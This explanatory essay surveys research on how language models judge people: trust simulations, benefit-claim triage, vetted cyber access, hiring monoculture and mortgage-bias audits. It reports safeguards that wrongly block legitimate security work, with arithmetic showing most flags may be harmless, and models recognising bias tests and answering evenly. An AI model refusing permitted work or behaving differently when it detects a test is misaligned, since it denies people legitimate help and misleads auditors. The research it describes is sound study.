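Valeria Lerman and Yaniv Dover tested how far five language models would rely on a manager, a borrower, someone asking for a donation, a trip guide and a babysitter. They varied the descriptions of these people by competence, benevolence and integrity, the three parts of trustworthiness in the model by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, and by demographic details such as age, gender and religion. The study appeared in *Proceedings of the Royal Society A* in 2026, according to Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People*.

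Lerman and Dover ran 43,200 simulations, an average of 1,728 for each model in each scenario, and compared the results with human participants' judgments. "Trust" here means only the model's answer, such as a stated willingness to lend, and doesn't imply that the model has feelings about anyone.

In most cases, the models' answers depended strongly on the three traits, and the overall pattern resembled the human one. This was especially true of newer models and of scenarios common in research on trust. Perhaps the training text contained more about those scenarios, and the models were partly reproducing what people have written about them.

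The models were more consistent than people, and they separated traits that people tended to merge. A parent who learns that a skilled, kind babysitter lied about a reference may begin to doubt her kindness too. A model that treats the traits separately would count the lie only against her integrity, so her skill could make up for it, much as Dana's eight years in one job made up for her missed payment on the scorecard. Letting strengths offset a fault seems reasonable for a loan, but a parent choosing a babysitter may be right to let one serious fault outweigh everything else.

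Researchers at Hebrew University describe the models' judgment as more rigid and less nuanced than people's. Rigidity can help, since human experts are often too inconsistent, but only if the model gives each factor roughly the right weight. A loan officer's prejudice affects the applicants at one branch, while the same prejudice in a model affects every applicant it assesses.

Age, religion and gender affected some models' answers in some cases, especially in the scenarios about money. American law bars lenders from considering an applicant's religion or sex, and the builder of a scorecard can comply by leaving both off the card. Complying is harder with free text, because an applicant may disclose her religion without being asked, for example by writing that she keeps the accounts for her mosque.

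The five models also differed, so a bank that switches to another supplier's model could change which applicants it trusts without deciding to. In some cases neither the three traits nor the demographic details predicted the answer well, so it is unclear what did.

Lerman and Dover's study can't show whether the models or the people judged better, because it did not measure anyone's actual conduct. Its borrowers were fictional, so they could not repay or default. By contrast, the researchers who tested Llama 3 as a substitute for a bail judge knew how the released defendants had behaved. The models' resemblance to people is also weak evidence that they judge well, since simple rules have often predicted better than people. The first version of Lerman and Dover's study dates from April 2025, so its results may not hold for the models that institutions use now.

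### Files on benefit claimants

Government agencies have begun to use AI on the kind of text that scorecards could not handle. New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) pays weekly compensation to people who can't work because of an injury. *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants* (Bradley, 2026) describes internal documents about a model that ACC trained to find claims it could "suspend quickly". The model may not be a language model, but it processes medical notes, letters from health providers, scans and transcripts of claimants' "recovery check-in" conversations with their case managers. Staff decide what to do about the claims it flags. They have reviewed 2,117 of these claims since June 2026, and suspensions have risen sharply.

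Bradley reports that the model is much better and faster than staff at finding claims to review and possibly suspend, but this doesn't show that the suspensions were right. A claimant who tells her case manager that she managed a short walk on Saturday might still be unable to stand through a shift. To measure accuracy, the corporation would have to check how many suspended claimants really could work. The model also looks only for people who may be getting too much, not for those getting too little. And if claimants learn that a model searches their conversations, they may say less, which would make the conversations less useful to case managers.

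Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a more limited use, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Its model selects claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for review, and the department says staff will make all the decisions. Honest claimants whom the model selects must still go through a review that others avoid, and critics have raised concerns about the stress this causes and about possible bias.

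### Who may use AI for hacking

AI companies themselves have to decide whom to trust with their models. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software is as useful to a thief as to the bank's security staff. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore block many requests about hacking and relax the restrictions for people they have vetted.

Under its Daybreak scheme, OpenAI decides on access by considering the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could contribute to cybersecurity more widely. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three levels of access.

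| Level | Who can apply | Main evidence | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business check, description of their security work | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations that carry out authorised attacks to test security | The above, plus proof such as professional certificates, published research or test reports | Two weeks |
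| Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | Proof of authority to test such systems, and of work that Red Team Access doesn't allow | None (in-depth review with the US government) |

Neither company tells applicants whether a person or an AI system assesses them. Most of the evidence is hard information. Anthropic asks for links to sources it can check independently, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Relying on hard information makes the process harder to cheat, but it favours people with certificates over equally honest people who have only a good reputation among colleagues.

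A language model makes its own judgment later, when an approved user asks for something. OpenAI warns that its safeguards may still block or slow a request or send it to another model, and that the model itself may refuse. A request can fail just because it is too ambiguous. For example, if an approved tester asks for code to break into a client's server, the model may have only a few lines of text from which to judge whether the client has agreed to the test.

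OpenAI expects its safeguards to affect only a small part of traffic, and says they may sometimes flag legitimate work. Both can be true even if most of the flags are mistakes. If 20 of 10,000 requests were malicious, a system that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would flag 18 malicious requests and about 100 harmless ones. It would affect only about 1.2% of the traffic, but about 85% of the flagged requests would be harmless.

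Applicants whom Anthropic refuses can apply again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence, and can keep using its ordinary models. Applicants whom OpenAI refuses can try again if the verification page offers another attempt. OpenAI's support staff can't override the decision or give details of the checks behind it, but users can contact them if a clearly defensive request is blocked.

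Applicants may have to reapply even when the company made the mistake. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected users. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not guarantee approval. *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on the company's forum, describes a user who passed the identity check but was still ineligible. According to the user, support staff said they could neither find out why nor pass the case on. This is only one person's account, but it fits the company's description of what its support staff can do.

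A person can contest a restriction only if they know about it. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic initially obscured when it was applying safeguards to people using its Fable 5 model, which angered AI researchers. The company later apologised. Without a notice, a user who got a poor answer could easily have concluded that the model couldn't give a better one.

### The same refusal everywhere

A person misjudged by one loan officer could try another bank, but that helps less if both banks use the same model. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) uses Kleinberg and Raghavan's term "algorithmic monoculture" for different decision-makers using the same system. It argues that even sharing only some components of a system makes it more likely that the same people will succeed or fail everywhere.

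Suppose 10,000 people each apply to five lenders, and every lender refuses 20% of them.

| How the lenders decide | People refused by all five |
|---|---|
| Each lender decides independently | 3 |
| Three lenders share one model and two share another, and the models' refusals are unrelated | 400 |
| All five use the same model in the same way | 2,000 |

Each lender refuses 2,000 people in all three cases, so no lender would notice a difference in its own figures. The first row is unrealistic, however. Lenders look at much the same credit records, and all five will probably refuse someone with no income, for good reason, whatever system they use.

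The best evidence on real decisions comes from hiring. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all screened applicants through one company, pymetrics. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as trust, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to recognise people who played like the client's current employees. These were not language models. They usually differed between positions, but they drew on the same games, and an applicant's results stayed on file for 330 days.

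On average, the models recommended against 41.8% of applications. If those decisions had been independent, about 3% of people who applied for four positions would have received negative recommendations for all four (0.418⁴). The actual figure was 10%. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% received negative recommendations for all ten, when independent decisions would have produced almost none.

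Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies. The number of applicants whom every company ignored was about what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is limited because the researchers designed the applications to be about equally attractive, so employers had little reason to keep rejecting the same ones. Real applicants differ, and some may fail repeatedly because they suit none of the jobs they want. The study of pymetrics did not test whether the games predict good work, so we can't know from it how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

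Bommasani and colleagues also found evidence against the worst fear, that some applicants would be rejected everywhere. They had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But people apply for far fewer than 495 jobs. In a more realistic simulation, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

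*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether monoculture makes some people more likely to be shut out completely, and argues that the loss of information is a stronger objection. The selective labels problem is one way information could be lost. If lenders use different models, someone one lender refuses may get a loan from another, and her repayments will show the first lender was wrong. If they all use the same model, nobody lends to her and the mistake stays hidden.

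The differences that Lerman and Dover found suggest that language models' judgments vary enough to give refused applicants some protection. Institutions also write their own instructions and hold different information about the same person, so even two that share a model may reach different decisions. Anthropic had instantly accepted the user whom OpenAI turned down, although both companies run their identity checks through the same firm, Persona. But differences between models help a refused applicant only if the next institution uses a different one, and she usually cannot tell whether it does.

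## Language models deciding mortgage applications

Language models are not yet a standard tool for predicting whether a borrower will repay. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) cites several studies in which language models did worse than established statistical models on tabular data, such as income and loan size. Language models are strongest with text, so some researchers propose combining them with a conventional model. Using a language model alone to approve or refuse mortgages still seems to be mainly experimental.

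Lenders commonly use AI for other tasks. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry survey in which 38% of mortgage lenders used AI in 2024. Of those, 63% relied on outside suppliers' systems for work such as sorting documents, underwriting and scoring risk. *Mortgage Sellers and Servicers* (Ncontracts, 2026) also lists chatbots, fraud detection and income calculation. These uses involve older kinds of AI as well as language models. A language model can still affect a decision that it doesn't make. If it reads a nurse's payslip and counts a one-off bonus as regular pay, the underwriting software will use the wrong income.

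### What the buyers of mortgages require

Lenders adopted Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's underwriting software in the 1990s, and both companies now have rules for lenders that use AI. Freddie Mac's *Guide Bulletin 2025-16* (2025) announced rules in December 2025 that took effect on 3 March 2026. Fannie Mae's *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) followed in April and took effect on 6 August.

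Fannie Mae requires lenders to have policies on how they develop, use and maintain AI and manage its risks, and to review these policies at least once a year. Lenders must hold their suppliers to equally protective standards. If Fannie Mae asks, they must also disclose what AI they use, what they use it for and what safeguards they have. Freddie Mac's rules are more prescriptive, according to Best Law Firms' *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Set New AI Standards for Mortgage Lenders* (2026). KPMG's *GSE Guidance on AI* adds that a lender must compensate the buyer of its loans for losses arising from its AI systems. Fannie Mae's letter has no such clause, so KPMG is presumably describing Freddie Mac's rules.

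That makes it clearer than it was before 2008 who pays for a bad loan. It doesn't help an applicant whom the AI wrongly refused, because there is no loan for anyone to buy. Fannie Mae's letter instructs lenders to obey the law, which changed three months later, but it doesn't require any particular test of accuracy or of differences between racial groups.

### Discrimination without intent

Regulation B had long covered disparate impact, in which a practice that looks neutral harms a protected group more than others without good reason. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the regulation's test for disparate impact and declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise such claims (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*).

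The new rule took effect on 21 July. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others have sued over it, arguing that the Act itself allows disparate-impact claims (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and both sides will file arguments until January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed a second lawsuit in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

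Mortgage applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court has interpreted as allowing them, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Subpart A* (2026). A lender could therefore face such a claim for using a model to decide mortgage applications, but not for using the same model to decide car loans.

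A lender can tell a language model to be fair and still get different answers for different groups, without anyone intending it.

### One application, two neighbourhoods

Agarwal and colleagues took 8,373 home loan applications that lenders in five states had refused in 2023. All were for homes in neighbourhoods where at least half the residents were Black or Hispanic, or at least 30% were Asian. For each application, the researchers found a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. They then gave language models two versions of the application, one with each neighbourhood.

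Only the neighbourhood's relative income and minority percentage changed, while the applicant's income, loan amount, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio stayed the same. The model had to approve or deny the loan and, if it denied it, choose from nine standard reasons.

The researchers tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards. They ran every application with no instruction about bias and with three instructions against it. The table gives the average difference in refusal rates between the two versions, in percentage points. A positive figure means more refusals for the minority neighbourhood.

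| Instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Be fair and obey the law | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Ignore the neighbourhood | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Act as a fair lending examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the versions with a White neighbourhood (20.6 points before rounding). Mistral-7B showed almost no gap. Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood more than halved Llama-3.1-8B's average gap but slightly widened Qwen's. No instruction helped all four models. The researchers used one generic chat format instead of the one each model was trained on, so the instructions might work differently in ordinary use.

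The gaps may also be larger than they would be at a real lender. The applications contained no credit score, savings or employment history, and a model with so little information may give more weight to the neighbourhood. The prompt also stated the neighbourhood's minority percentage. Agarwal and colleagues treat this figure as a neutral-looking stand-in for race, but a lender that gave it to a model would have trouble calling it neutral. A lender would more plausibly supply an address, and the study doesn't show how much a model would infer from one.

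### The reasons for refusal

Suppose Dana applies for a mortgage and the lender refuses her because her debts take up too much of her income. If the notice gives that reason, she can pay off her car loan and reapply. If it also lists "collateral" and "other", she may spend a year saving for a larger deposit she didn't need, and she has no way to act on "other" or dispute it.

Agarwal and colleagues compared the reasons a model gave when it had refused both versions of an application. Mistral-7B looked fair when judged by its decisions alone, but it did badly on this comparison. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it gave "other" as a reason in 51.3% of refusals, compared with 7.7% for the same applicants in White neighbourhoods. It also gave more reasons on average for the Hispanic neighbourhoods (3.47 against 2.56).

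Some of the reasons the models gave for refusals had no basis in the application. Llama-Open-Finance-8B cited credit history in 52.6% of refusals for Black neighbourhoods in Georgia and 45.9% of those for matched White neighbourhoods, although the prompt included no credit history. Llama-3.1-8B cited collateral more often for minority neighbourhoods, even though the loan was the same share of the home's value in both versions. Real lenders cite collateral less often for applicants of colour than for comparable White applicants, according to Federal Reserve research that Agarwal and colleagues cite. But like the models, they give "other" as the reason more often.

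Instructions against bias could make the models' reasons vaguer. The researchers made 60 comparisons, one for each combination of model, state and minority group. With no instruction, the models gave "other" as a reason significantly more often for the minority neighbourhood in 20 of them. That rose to 35 when the models were told to be fair and 29 when they were told to act as examiners, but fell to 15 when they were told to ignore the neighbourhood. The paper concludes that such instructions increase this gap, but that holds for only two of the three.

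Lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, and the changes the CFPB lists don't include this duty. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule, which requires a lender to give specific principal reasons and not just cite its internal standards. A notice that said only "other" would probably break the rule. But the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so if it gave "credit history" as a reason without any basis, this could easily go unnoticed.

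### Changing only the name

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no comparable bias in newer models. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the requests concerned invented job applicants, borrowers seeking consumer credit, and emergency patients. They used 12 profiles of each kind and gave each profile 40 names that suggested a person's race and sex. The models rated profiles from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked profiles in groups of four.

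The researchers planned 36 comparisons. For each combination of the three fields and three formats, they compared three minority groups with White people, and women with men. About two of 36 tests would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level, so they applied a stricter standard, and none of the differences met it. The closest thing to a pattern favoured minorities. Borrowers with Black names were rated 0.045 points higher than those with White names, a difference that would have counted as significant in a single test.

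The strength of a result like this depends on how small a bias the test could detect. In lending, the ratings could detect a difference of about 0.04 points, but the rankings could easily have missed a difference smaller than 0.13 of a position. For comparison, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 of a position.

The researchers also nearly reported a false finding of bias. When they reworded the instructions for job applicants, Black names seemed to get ratings about 0.4 points lower than White names. Their schedule had paired the Black names with weaker applications, and the gap vanished once they compared equivalent applications.

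### Rating, ranking and sharing out money

Vohra and Ravikiran asked whether a result from *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) also held for hiring, lending and medicine. Lukk gave 14 models invented requests for help with rent, medical bills or education, again using names to signal race and sex.

When the models rated one request at a time, they slightly favoured minorities. Asian claimants scored 0.05 points higher than White claimants on the five-point scale, and Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher. When the same models ranked several requests together, Asian claimants ranked 0.067 positions below White claimants. Hispanic claimants also ranked lower, though the difference could be due to chance, and Black claimants ranked about the same as White claimants. An auditor would therefore have reported a bias for or against Asian claimants depending on whether they used only ratings or only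 rankings.

The two formats may give different results because a model can rate every deserving request a 4 but has to rank one last, so a slight preference that disappears in whole-number ratings can decide the order. Lukk also cites research in which comparing people side by side brought out associations that were largely absent when people were judged separately. Neither explanation is certain. Vohra and Ravikiran found no reversal in their three fields, but they allowed ties, and they suggest that part of Lukk's result may come from forcing an order.

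In a third format, the models divided $10,000 among the claimants. When the requests differed only in the claimant's name, most models gave everyone the same amount nearly every time. When the claimants' stories also differed, the average gap between White claimants and other groups rose from $36 to $121.

What claimants wrote about their own conduct mattered much more. Claimants who were taking steps to fix a problem such as drinking got $795 more than those with the same problem who were not.

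### Do the models recognise a test?

Equal shares for identical requests could mean that the models treat people equally, or that they recognise a test of bias and respond accordingly. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models their earlier prompts and asked what each request had been for. When four profiles were identical except for names associated with different races, the models described 89% of the requests as tests of fairness or bias, and they had ranked all four profiles equally every time. But they described requests as tests and ranked profiles equally just as often when the profiles differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so we can't conclude anything specific about race from the equal ranks.

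The models almost never described a single profile, or a group of profiles of varying quality, as a test of bias, so recognizing a test seems unlikely to explain the lack of bias in their ratings and yes-or-no decisions. But their answers depended on how the researchers asked. When the researchers offered "a test of fairness" as one of five answers, the models chose it for 74% of the groups in which the profiles varied in quality but the names all suggested the same race and sex.

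### Why the audits disagree

| | Agarwal and colleagues | Vohra and Ravikiran | Lukk | Tripathy and Buckmann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal of race | Neighbourhood's minority percentage | Name | Name | Name |
| Decision | Mortgages | Jobs, consumer credit, emergency care | Financial aid | Mortgages |
| Models | Four small | Five recent, large | Fourteen, from small to leading | Three small or medium |
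| Racial gap in decisions | Clear in three models | None significant | Small, direction varied with format | None significant |

Agarwal and colleagues used small, older models, and Qwen3.5 has about fifty times as many weights as any of them. Size and age may explain part of the difference in results, but they can't explain all of it. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gaps in the neighbourhood study, yet Tripathy and Buckmann found that it approved mortgage applicants with Black and White names at similar rates.

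Tripathy and Buckmann's applications also included a credit score, which may have reduced the effect of race. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the same models both signals, with and without a credit score. Vohra and Ravikiran's result doesn't show that large models would pass the neighbourhood test, which no one has yet tried on them.

### Equal approvals and hidden differences

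Tripathy and Buckmann, who work at the Bank of England, also examined the models' internal workings. Their main test used Gemma-3-12B, a medium-sized model from Google, and 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.3% of applicants with White names and 27.1% of those with Black names.

The model processes a prompt through 48 layers, each producing a long list of numbers. At each layer, the researchers subtracted the average list for White names from the average list for Black names. The difference grew across the layers, then almost disappeared in the final one.

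To test whether this difference could affect decisions, they multiplied it by as much as 40 and added it to the model's numbers for 32 approved applicants with White names. In some of the middle layers, this turned almost all the approvals into refusals. Subtracting the difference from the numbers for refused applicants with Black names produced few approvals. The difference between two groups of White names, or two groups of Black names, had much less effect, but it was also smaller to begin with.

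This shows that amplifying information linked to race can change the model's decisions, but not that race influenced its ordinary decisions, which were nearly identical.

Their experiment with instructions is closer to what could go wrong at a lender. They had another language model search for wording that would lower approvals for Black names without mentioning race. One of the resulting instructions was to favour applicants whose presentation, including name and region, resembled that of the most successful past borrowers. With that instruction, Gemma approved 37.6% of applications with White names and 10.0% of those with Black names. The least successful of the four searches produced a gap of less than two points, so the effect depends heavily on the wording. But a lender could write a similar instruction without thinking about race, and an audit that used different instructions would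 not reveal the problem.

### Who would have repaid?

Vohra and Ravikiran's results don't show whether the models can pick out good borrowers. A model that refused everyone would pass a test for racial bias in its decisions, and so would one that approved applicants by tossing a coin, if the test was large enough. The neighbourhood study does show that an irrelevant detail changed some decisions, which is a fault regardless of who would have repaid. But when a model refuses an applicant in one neighbourhood and approves her in another, we can't tell which decision was wrong.

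In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) tested ten older open models on loan records from Ghana, Germany and the United States, and treated the labels in those records as showing who repaid. When the models received the applicants' details in a standard data format, none beat a simple regression equation fitted to the same kind of records. Most did no better than a rule that approved everyone or refused everyone. The equation had an advantage because it had learned from hundreds of past outcomes, while the language models had seen none. Showing the models a few labelled examples improved their predictions.

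Today's models may do much better, but someone has to test them on loans with known outcomes to find out. The 8,373 applications in the neighbourhood study are no use for that test, because lenders refused them all.
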